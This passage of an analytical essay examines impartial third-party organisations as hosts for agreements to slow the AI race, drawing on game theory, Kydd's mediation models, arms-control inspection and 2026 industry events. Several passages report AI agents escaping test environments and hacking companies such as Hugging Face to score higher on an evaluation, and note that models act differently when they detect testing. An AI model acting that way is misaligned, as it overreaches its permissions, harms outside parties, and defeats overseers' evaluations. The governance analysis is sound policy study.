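# Impartial third-party organisations as hosts for agreements to slow the AI race

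## AI races and agreements to reduce them

An AI race is a competition in which each developer or state gives up safety or caution for fear of falling behind. The main competitors in 2026 are a handful of American companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta), their Chinese counterparts, and the governments of the United States and China. Many people inside the race say they would like it to go more slowly, but they lack a way to slow down without handing the lead to somebody less careful. A race-reduction agreement would provide one by having competitors limit, slow or make visible their AI development on condition that the others do the same. Somebody would have to run the agreement, and one proposal is to use a specialised, impartial organisation with no stake in who wins.

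Developers train an AI model by running a program that works through huge amounts of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model does its tasks well. Training takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and the companies that make them are called frontier labs. Training a frontier model currently takes many thousands of advanced chips. For that reason, Barnett and Scher (2025) think in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that rivals can probably see much of each other's work, though they warn that this could change.

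### How careful competitors come to take risks

Suppose two labs are equally advanced, and managers at both believe three more months of testing would make their next model much safer. If Lab A does the testing and Lab B doesn't, B releases first and takes the customers. A's managers know this, and they know B's managers are thinking the same about them. So both labs skip the testing, even though neither is reckless and both would have preferred that they both test.

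States may be competing for more than customers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) considers a contest between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. It argues that building very powerful AI is faster and easier without regard for safety. A race therefore leaves less time, money and staff for work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). It also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the dangers harder. If officials believe that the winner will dominate the loser for good, they may accept a serious risk of losing control of the technology rather than come second.

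A competitor's own caution does not protect it from a less cautious rival. Competitors will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them may decide how much risk everyone faces. There are also more than two competitors. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on human-level general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

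It is far from clear that the two states are already racing in this sense. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they trace most of the talk of a race to American sources. A secret programme would leave few public signs, but that doubt does not affect their further point that China may feel compelled to race if its leaders come to believe that the United States is racing.

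### Two problems that look the same from outside

When two rivals both push ahead, an observer cannot tell from that alone what either of them wants. They may be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by pushing on whatever the other does. Or they may be in an assurance problem, in which each would hold back if it were sure that the other would. Here are the four possible outcomes, scored from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) for one of the two sides:

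| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance problem |
|---|---|---|
| This side pushes on, the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both push on | 2 | 2 |
| This side holds back, the rival pushes on | 1 | 1 |

The two games differ only in the order of their top two scores, but this changes what an agreement has to do. In the assurance problem, knowing that B is holding back is enough for A to hold back too. It isn't enough in the prisoner's dilemma, because A would still gain a point by pushing on.

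With the scores in the table, holding back is the better choice for A if A thinks B is more likely than not to hold back too. If A regards being left behind as a disaster and scores it at minus 5 instead of 1, A needs to be more than seven-eighths sure that B will hold back. Two governments could therefore both prefer a slower pace and still race, because neither can be that sure based on the other's promises.

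Penalties for cheating can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem. In the earlier example of the prisoner's dilemma, imagine that a side loses 2 points if it is caught cheating on a faithful partner. When the chance of being caught is above one half, that side scores more on average by keeping the agreement than by cheating. In both problems, then, an agreement depends on someone finding out what each side is doing, and on the other sides believing the findings.

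Journalists often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Whether that model fits depends largely on what each side expects to happen if it wins. A side that expects the winner to keep control of superintelligence, and rule with it, has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma, while one that thinks a hurried winner will probably lose control, to everyone's ruin, has no reason to rush. Rendall and colleagues hold that both states have a vital interest in averting the race, which puts them much closer to the assurance problem. But the two governments may not see it the same way, and neither can observe how the other ranks the outcomes. A prudent drafter would therefore plan for the prisoner's dilemma, even though the real situation may be more favourable.

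Another argument is that the leader needs no agreement to slow down. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese labs are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They learn from American models, copy methods that American labs have already proved, and train on similar material at lower cost. If American labs held back their new models for six months, Chinese labs would go six months without new American models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American compute or automated research would shrink the lead more, though probably not eliminate it.

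If those estimates are right, the United States would lose less by slowing down alone than most people assume. But the argument assumes that the follower depends on the leader, so it is much less reassuring for one American lab worried about another. It also doesn't address the risks the follower may itself choose to take.

### Three agreements in miniature

The simplest race-reduction agreement is a cap on training compute, in which the parties promise not to train any model with more than a fixed amount of processing power. A cap is attractive because chips are physical objects that people can count. Its weakness is that compute is only a proxy for what people fear. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will, in the long run, let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a cap that constrains developers today may have little effect later.

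A pause triggered by a capability threshold targets dangerous abilities directly. The parties test their models for abilities such as breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help. When a model reaches the agreed level, every party stops training stronger models until certain safeguards are in place. The idea goes back at least to the period of GPT-4 and Claude 2, when *Coordinated Pausing* proposed such a scheme for the labs. The paper describes a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause if tests reveal sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is strong support for the principle, but the group was small and the statement leaves open which capabilities are dangerous enough. Measuring an ability is also much harder than counting chips. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave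 differently as a result.

Some agreements require disclosure without restricting what the parties do. Under a duty to notify, each party must tell the others, perhaps within a few days, when one of its systems causes or nearly causes serious harm. Without such a duty, disclosure can take months. On 18 September 2026, Google reported that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a security test in May. The report followed an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

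### The work that starts after signature

Before a cap on compute can bind anyone, someone has to set the threshold and decide how to count compute, including whether the count restarts from zero when an old model gets extra training. Then someone has to keep records of where the chips are and which large training runs the parties have declared. Because those records can be false, someone also has to check them against what is there, by visiting data centres or by some other method.

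An inspector might find that a cluster of chips ran for three weeks longer than its owner declared. The owner may have been hiding a training run, or the chips may have been serving ordinary customers and a clerk made a mistake. The inspector can report the extra three weeks, but someone must separately judge compliance by deciding whether they amount to a breach. If the owner objects that the inspectors misread the logs, or that the rule never covered this sort of use, someone must also settle the dispute before the other parties give up on the whole agreement.

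The host's last job is to amend the rules as the technology advances. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of task Claude models could manage rose from about an hour and a half to 12 hours in a single year. A limit that seemed strict when the agreement was signed may therefore be useless eighteen months later.

The other two agreements create the same six jobs in different proportions: setting thresholds, keeping records, inspecting, judging compliance, settling disputes and amending the rules. Under a pause, most of the work is in thresholds and tests. A duty to notify requires little inspection until one party suspects another of withholding a notification, and then it requires a lot.

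None of this has to wait for a decision to slow down. Barnett and Scher, who want an eventual worldwide halt to frontier development, argue first for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop if governments ever choose to. They believe that the default course of AI development is likely to end in human extinction. Many readers will disagree, but the case for having the means ready doesn't depend on that belief, and a government can want them even if it never expects to use them.

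### Why the matter is pressing in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, had broken out of the closed system where it was testing them. Once online, they hacked Hugging Face, Modal Labs and possibly other companies. According to Axios, they did this to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion a week before it learned the cause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, and that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed break-ins by their own models, and Google did so later.

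A week after OpenAI's disclosure, staff at the leading labs published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi) reproduces the full text. The signatories wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, because the world lacks them. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

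In a letter of 4 September on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to work together and said coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, then published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for his change of mind: AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a swarm of more capable misaligned agents might do. His plan has three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the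 extent that compliance can be verified. Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to the first step. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

However, Amodei wants to slow AI development rather than stop it, and he wants the US to stay ahead of China. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers. His reasons are understandable, but his third step would require Chinese officials to join a slowdown whose American advocates intend to keep China behind, and they may object to that. The US and China have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

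In that second essay, of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Nobody makes such a move in a strict prisoner's dilemma, so the delay is evidence that the labs are not in one. The evidence is weak because smaller research runs went on, which recovers part of the lost time, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains. Amodei calls six weeks substantial, since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading, eleven days after the company's stock market debut, proves little about what restraint costs, but investors were evidently not alarmed. A few hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president,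 Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities.

By December, the heads of two leading labs had each proposed limits, but neither set can work until somebody sets the thresholds and checks the results. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow. Amodei himself favours legislation, because voluntary measures will not reach every company.

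A country's laws can bind its own labs but not foreign rivals, and opponents of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. No legislature has authority over rival states, so slowing a race between them depends on what they agree to and whom they trust to carry it out. The rivals could carry out an agreement themselves or give that work to a third party.

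## What makes a third party impartial

A third party to an agreement to slow the AI race is any person, state or organisation that helps to operate the agreement without being one of the rivals it restrains. Switzerland, a panel of retired professors or an auditing firm could be one. Whether the rivals should trust a third party depends on four properties that people often confuse. Neutrality means taking no side in the rivals' quarrel. Impartiality means applying the same rules and standards of evidence to every party, whoever gains from the result. Independence means freedom from instruction, pressure or punishment by any party, and credibility means being believed.

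### Four properties that come apart

Suppose an inspector finds that Lab A hid a training run and Lab B hid nothing. If he cares most about staying neutral, he may write that both labs have room for improvement. Nobody could accuse him of taking a side, but he has treated B unfairly. An impartial inspector would report only A's breach, even though A would probably accuse her of working for B. An inspector from a country allied with B isn't neutral, but she can still be impartial if she judges both labs' logs by the same rules.

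Independence doesn't make anyone fair. The director of a well-funded foundation answers to nobody, but he may still treat every gap in a Chinese record as a breach and every gap in an American one as a clerical error. An official on loan from one party's government may be fair for years, but her ministry may then recall her for being fair.

Credibility is the most slippery of the four, because it depends on the listener. The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, compares two wartime messages. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn General Galtieri that the British would fight. Haig's sympathies lay with Britain, though he tried to act impartially, and the warning was true. Galtieri didn't believe it. In 1999 Russian envoys gave the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, a similar warning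 about a NATO ground invasion, and he accepted NATO's terms. Russia was on Serbia's side, and Kydd thinks that is why Milosevic listened. (Kydd acknowledges a rival account, on which Russia had already drifted away from Milosevic and the invasion threat mattered little.)

A third party may not prevent a conflict even if everyone believes its findings. Brundage points out in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that hardly anybody doubted the International Atomic Energy Agency's main conclusions about Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran was still bombed.

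### Seven roles

How much of each property a third party needs depends on its job. There are at least seven jobs it could take.

| Role | What the third party does | What the parties most need from it |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | Provides rooms, visas and secure lines | Entry for every delegation on equal terms |
| Mediator | Carries offers and suggests terms | Honest advice about the other side |
| Secretariat | Keeps registers, circulates notices, calls meetings | Accuracy and equal treatment |
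| Holder of confidential data | Stores declarations that rivals may not read | Secrecy |
| Inspector | Visits, tests and reports the facts | Skill and one standard of evidence |
| Judge | Decides whether the facts amount to a breach | An even reading of the rules, without fear of punishment |
| Joint developer | Builds advanced AI on behalf of all the parties | Fair shares in the product |

One body can do several of these jobs. At medieval trade fairs, private judges also kept records of merchants accused of cheating, which traders could consult before dealing with a stranger. Some jobs are awkward to combine. A mediator wants to preserve the agreement, but an inspector may have to report something that ends it. A joint developer is barely a third party, because it has its own product and would gain from strict limits on everyone else.

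### The peacemaker nobody believes

Kydd used a model in 2003 to argue that it can be a mistake for a go-between to favour neither side. Haig, in contrast, wrote that an honest broker must above all be neutral.

In Kydd's model, two sides bargain over a pie worth 1. Side 1 holds most of it and would rather keep things as they are than fight. Side 2 may be willing to fight for more, but Side 1 can't tell. A mediator who knows a little about Side 2's willingness to fight may speak to Side 1, which then makes an offer that Side 2 either accepts or fights. The mediator faces no direct penalty for anything she says, and Side 1 can't check it. Economists call this cheap talk. She loses something if there is a fight, and she may also care how the pie is divided. Kydd calls her biased towards the side whose preferences about the division she shares, or unbiased if she has none.

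Suppose the unbiased mediator, who only wants peace, learns that Side 2 is probably bluffing. If she tells Side 1, it will offer less, which raises the risk of a fight because her information may be wrong. If she says that Side 2 is serious, Side 1 will offer more and the risk will fall. She will therefore say that Side 2 is serious whatever she has learned, and Side 1 will ignore her because it can work this out too.

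In the example Kydd graphs, the mediator has a strong temptation to lie. Side 1 holds 0.6 of the pie, has a 40% chance of winning a fight, and would lose 0.3 by fighting. Side 2 would lose somewhere between 0 and 0.4, and the mediator's information about this loss is right 60% of the time. She hears that the loss is high, so Side 2 is probably bluffing. If she reports this truthfully and Side 1 believes her, Side 1's best offer is 0.50 of the pie, with a 20% chance of a fight. If she lies, Side 1's best offer is about 0.58, and the chance of a fight drops to about 3%.

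Now suppose the mediator also loses 0.3 from a fight and values each unit of Side 1's share at *b*. On average, telling the truth is worth 0.48*b* − 0.06 to her and lying is worth about 0.416*b* − 0.01. When *b* is zero, lying is better for her. Telling the truth is better for her only when *b* is above roughly 0.78, which means she must care about Side 1's share almost four-fifths as much as Side 1 does. If *b* is above about 1.4, she is tempted to lie in the other direction. To keep the offer down, she will say that Side 2 is bluffing even when she has heard that it is ready to fight.

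Kydd's unbiased mediator favours neither party, but she wants peace and shades the evidence to get it. An impartial inspector, as defined above, would not do that, so the result isn't an argument against impartiality. The model is better read as a warning about peacemakers, and it applies to any host organisation. If the organisation's budget, jobs and director's reputation all depend on the agreement's survival, its staff have a motive to overlook a breach that would end the agreement.

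### Vouching for a rival

Kydd's later model is closer to the work of inspectors, who usually have to say whether a state keeps its word rather than whether it will fight. He set it out first in a working paper, *The Honest Broker* (Kydd, 2005), and then in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd, 2006).

Each side can cooperate or defect. A trustworthy side prefers to cooperate if the other side does, as in the assurance problem, while an untrustworthy side prefers to defect whatever the other side does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Neither side knows which kind the other is. The mediator knows something about both sides, perhaps from how they behaved in an earlier dispute.

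In a simple example, a third party values cooperation between two sides at 1 and mutual defection at 0, and she has learned that Side 1 has only a 30% chance of keeping its word. If she warns Side 2, both sides will defect. If she vouches for Side 1, Side 2 will cooperate, which gives a 30% chance of mutual cooperation and a 70% chance that Side 1 exploits Side 2. If she doesn't mind the exploitation, she will vouch for Side 1, as she would for anyone, so Side 2 learns nothing from her word. If she favours Side 1, she has even less reason to give a warning. She will warn Side 2 only if she values the exploitation below about minus 0.43.

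A mediator who deals with the parties only once is credible if she would rather see no deal than see either side cheated. Kydd's published conditions are that she cares about the issue, prefers a moderate settlement, and isn't too averse to conflict. She isn't credible if she favours one side or cares only about cooperation. If she expects to deal with the parties again, wanting to keep a reputation for honesty can outweigh slight bias or indifference, but not strong bias or indifference.

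The two models lead to the same conclusion about a pure peacemaker but different conclusions about a biased mediator, because the mediator has to answer a different question in each. I can believe a friend who advises me to give something up, because she would have spared me if she could. But building trust requires reassuring each side about the other, and my rival has no reason to accept my friend's word about me.

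The wider dispute among theorists is partly about definitions. Robert Rauchhaus found that neutral mediators can be credible about resolve, which seems to contradict Kydd's first model. But Kydd notes that Rauchhaus calls a mediator neutral when her preferred settlement lies between the two on offer, whereas Kydd's unbiased mediator has no preferred settlement.

### The evidence, and what it says about inspectors

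Kydd cites several studies of real disputes. Barbara Walter found that governments and rebels were 39% more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator than on their own. Patrick Regan found that conflicts lasted longer when outsiders intervened neutrally than when they took a side. Christopher Gelpi studied mediation by state leaders in crises between 1918 and 1988, and found that a challenger did worse when it was allied with the mediator, which fits Kydd's prediction that biased mediators succeed by getting concessions from the side they favour.

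This evidence offers some support for using biased mediators, but not strong support. Outsiders choose which conflicts to enter, and neutral outsiders may end up with the most stubborn conflicts. The interventions Regan studied also include much more than talking. Gelpi's result could reflect an ally's leverage as easily as its honesty. None of the three studied inspectors, so applying their findings on one-off mediators to a standing inspectorate relies on reasoning rather than data.

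An inspectorate has its own evidence. Kydd points out that a mediator who only relays what the parties tell her can't prevent bluffing, because they will bluff to her as well. An inspectorate can also show its evidence to others, so they needn't rely on its word alone. Because it reports year after year, it has a reputation to lose, as in the repeated version of the trust model, but this keeps it honest only if its mistakes eventually come to light.

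An inspectorate mostly loses the advantage of bias because it has to convince both sides. Washington would believe a friendly inspectorate that cleared China, but Beijing would learn nothing when the same inspectorate cleared the United States. The danger of relying on a peacemaker remains, and is probably worse with a permanent staff than with a visiting envoy.

### Three hard cases

A small state that has stayed out of every alliance for a century might still sell a third of its exports to China. Such a state is neutral, and its officials may well be impartial, but it isn't independent, because China could respond to an unfavourable finding by closing its market. This matters less if the state only hosts meetings and leaves the findings to others. If its own civil servants judged compliance, the United States would have good reason to doubt any finding that cleared China.

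An expert body needs people who have worked at the leading AI companies, since somebody who has never worked on a frontier model may not notice when a test has gone wrong. But a body staffed entirely by such people may not be impartial. They may own shares in their old employers or hope to return to them. Even if they don't, they may have come to see their old company's habits as normal, and so hold other labs to a standard that favours it.

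Former employees can also be harsh critics of a lab. Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that Beth Barnes described herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. She left in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop tests of AI models, and founded Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), the best-known outside evaluator. An evaluator's past job at a lab is a reason to check for bias, but that bias could be for or against the lab. Chinese officials could still fairly object to a body whose experts all came from American labs.

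METR is also central to the hardest case, in which an outside evaluator works inside a laboratory that pays it or gives it access. In September, Amodei promised employee-like access and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman matched the promise of access, and OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were nonetheless seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

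Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic already ran a joint business group with Accenture. These ties are hard to reconcile with the requirements Anthropic set out in October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* summarises those requirements as expertise, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and independence, with no shares in the company and no financial dependence on it.

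METR comes closer. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly that it thinks a redaction is unjustified, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But Anthropic chose METR, whereas regulators send bank examiners without needing the bank's consent.

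METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, although the companies give it access and free use of their models. It has been willing to publish unwelcome findings. In May METR (2026) wrote that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its own conclusion. In November, after an 11-week review separate from the embedded programme, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and said that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's complaint that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other labs how to speed up. That is a serious reason, particularly for anyone who wants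 to slow the race, but the cuts mean the public has to take METR's word for its estimate.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it fired three employees, two of whom believed the reason was their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports. Whoever is right, dismissals like these may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, even if no one acts against the evaluators themselves.

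On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months, and OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but observes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the main point of embedding assessors. Sydney Von Arx, who founded another safety research group, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees, mostly approved ones. OpenAI replied, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers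 worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The difference between METR's current access at Anthropic and at OpenAI may be the most important fact for an agreement to slow the AI race. METR has broad access at Anthropic, but its agreed assessment at OpenAI covers one large training run, a narrower scope than it had proposed. Even fair staff can't hold both labs to the same standard of evidence if each lab decides what they may see. An agreement could fix this by specifying what access the labs must give.

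### A working test

These cases suggest four questions to put to any candidate, with the answers judged role by role:

1. **Does it apply the same rules to everyone?** One check is to swap the names in an old case file, give it to different staff, and see whether the decision changes.
2. **Does it use the same standard of evidence?** It should need as much proof to clear a party as to clear that party's rival, and have the same access to both.
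3. **Can any party punish it for an unwelcome finding?** The punishment might be a lost contract, a closed door, a trade ban or a dismissed informant. Some exposure is inevitable, so the useful question is how much harm one party could do alone.
4. **Can others check its reasons?** If secrets prevent publication, experts whom the rivals trust should at least be able to read the full evidence and say whether it supports the finding.

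A venue could do badly on the second and fourth questions without much harm, since it makes no findings. An inspector and a judge both need good answers to all four. The judge also needs the inspector's evidence to be sound, because one-sided evidence can lead even a fair judge to a one-sided ruling.

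## The argument for giving the work to a third party

Rivals who agree to slow the AI race could check on each other themselves, or they could delegate the work, which means granting authority to a body that then acts within set limits without asking them each time. The argument for delegating to a third party has five premises:

1. Both rivals would be better off if both held back.
2. Neither can rely on the other's word that it is holding back.
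3. If the rivals inspect each other, the inspectors learn secrets, and other people disbelieve their findings.
4. A third party would expose fewer secrets, or more people would believe it.
5. The rivals can build such a body and keep it honest.

If all five premises are true, both rivals have a reason to hand over the work. None is obvious, and the argument fails if any is false.

### Why promises are not enough

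The usual case for mutual restraint is about safety, but Rendall and colleagues give two further reasons that should matter even to a government that doesn't care about AI safety. The first is that at most one side can win a race to superintelligence, so any government that races may lose. The second is that a race could start a war. It would push both governments to let AI make more military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones. And because nobody can count AI capability as they can missiles, each government could enter a war believing it was stronger.

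The obvious objection is that a government confident of winning has nothing to gain by holding back. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this to a much milder agreement, in which the United States and China would only declare and monitor their largest training runs. If a big lead in AI proves lasting and decisive, Daley expects the trailing side to welcome the agreement and the leading side to stay out. History gives the objection some support, since *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

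Premise 1 requires only that each side prefer mutual restraint to a race that either might lose. The side that is ahead can have that preference if it is unsure of keeping its lead or of controlling what it builds. A host organisation can't create the preference, so the argument applies only when both governments already have it.

Premise 2 is truer of some rivals than of others. Journalists and employees who talk publicly reveal a good deal about American labs without inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) predicts that open societies are easier to monitor from outside. It found that the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage against the Soviet Union, and therefore favoured inspections while the Soviet Union resisted them. An American promise may need less checking than a Chinese one, which would make inspections matter more to Washington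 than to Beijing.

Coe and Vaynman disagree that arms control is rare because states fear cheating. A state that wants its rival to trust it can allow enough inspection to make secret cheating impossible, which leaves the question of why states so seldom do this.

### What inspectors learn by accident

Coe and Vaynman argue that an inspector who can see whether a state is arming can usually see other things too. In their model, state B could arm in secret. State A offers B a better settlement of their dispute in return for not arming, and B decides whether to admit monitors. If B arms anyway, A has some chance of noticing, in which case the deal ends. Monitors improve that chance, but they may also improve A's prospects in a war or an arms race, because they learn where B is weak.

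A deal therefore needs monitoring that is good enough that B expects to lose by cheating, but discreet enough that A would rather keep the deal than exploit what its monitors have learned. Some level of monitoring will meet both conditions if inspection reveals little of military value, but there may be no such level if it reveals a lot. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. They show that without this trade-off a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. In an appendix, they find that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

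Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, yet his officials kept obstructing international inspectors. Drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that he was protecting his own life. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to enter them, but he also lived there. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

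A state may also want to hide a weakness. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections because they might show foreigners how far Britain's stocks of war material had dwindled. Ministers worried that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to protect it from Germany.

Coe and Vaynman say the arms races they studied account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure doesn't show how much of the spending harmless inspection would have prevented, since the governments had other reasons to arm. Vaynman later studied one influence outside this model. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), she argues that uncertainty caused by political change at home can make arms control possible.

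AI data centres, like Saddam's palaces, are hard to inspect because inspectors could learn more than they need to check compliance. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technologies with both civilian and military uses complicate arms control. Daley borrows its comparison of missile silos, which are easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter might make beer, vaccines or a weapon, and places AI between the two. A large cluster of chips is a visible industrial site, but it may handle online shopping, scientific research and intelligence work in the same week. To check that a training run stayed under a cap, an inspector might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and records of how heavily the chips were used. The same information could reveal how fast the country can mobilise its computing power and how a leading lab organises its most valuable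 work.

Better monitoring technology may not solve the problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that it can also make espionage more effective. Daley adds that a government has to consider what a rival might later infer from inspection data using more advanced AI. Exposure may do the most damage to cyber weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that these get almost all their value from secrecy, whereas explosives still work after an inspector has counted them.

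The other half of premise 3, that people disbelieve a rival's findings, is only partly true. If American inspectors report that a Chinese lab broke the cap, American officials will probably believe them, and in a two-party agreement that may be enough. Disbelief matters when the United States needs help from an ally, which would want more than an American accusation before it stopped selling chipmaking equipment to China. It also matters in Beijing, where officials who think their lab is innocent will see the accusation as a pretext.

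### What a third party could add

A third party could inspect a state without passing everything it sees to the state's rival. Coe and Vaynman suggest giving a monitor all the access it needs on condition that it reveals only whether the state is complying. In principle, this avoids the trade-off altogether. But they warn that a state may fear the monitor is biased and would keep quiet about the rival's cheating. It may also fear that the rival's spies will infiltrate the monitor, as American spies reportedly did with UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq.

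Spies are probably a harder problem than bias. Governments can look for bias in a host's past decisions, but a successful spy leaves no such record. A host that inspects both sides is also an attractive target because it holds both sides' secrets in one place. But premise 4 requires only that the host leak less than rival inspectors would, and rival inspectors report to the rival as part of their job. A body that strictly limits what its inspectors can record and keep could well meet that standard, but its neutral status alone is no reason to think that it does.

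*Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998) gives a more general account of why states delegate. It identifies centralisation and independence as the two key properties of formal organisations. A centralised body does a job in one place for all its members, and an independent one can do it without taking orders from any of them. A joint committee of American and Chinese officials would be centralised but not independent, because each half would answer to its own government.

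*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) proposed that states centralise more when they are unsure how others are behaving, when more states are involved, and when cheating is more tempting. The first condition is the most relevant to AI. Two states can sustain a bargain by repaying cooperation with cooperation and cheating with cheating. But if neither can see clearly what the other is doing, they will sometimes retaliate when the other has complied or fail to retaliate when it has cheated, and both will gain less from the bargain. A central body can establish what happened and whether there was an excuse, so that if one side then retaliates, everyone can tell that it is retaliating rather than cheating.

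The third party doesn't need the power to punish violators itself. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, panels ruled on violations and left the injured state to retaliate within set limits.

A central body saves the most work when many states would otherwise have to deal with each other in pairs. This is a weaker reason to use one for an AI agreement, at least at first, because the United States and China are only one pair. Daley thinks the agreement would have to include other countries that host chips and cloud services, in which case a central body would save more work.

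Koremenos and colleagues concede that states remain wary of central bodies because these may waste money or expand their own authority. Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the power of states, see such institutions as little more than tools of powerful states. Koremenos and colleagues reply that states wouldn't fight so hard over the design of institutions if it made no difference. This is good evidence that governments expect design to matter, though they can be wrong.

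The treaty record suggests that delegation is fairly common in arms control. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, reports on a random sample of agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security:

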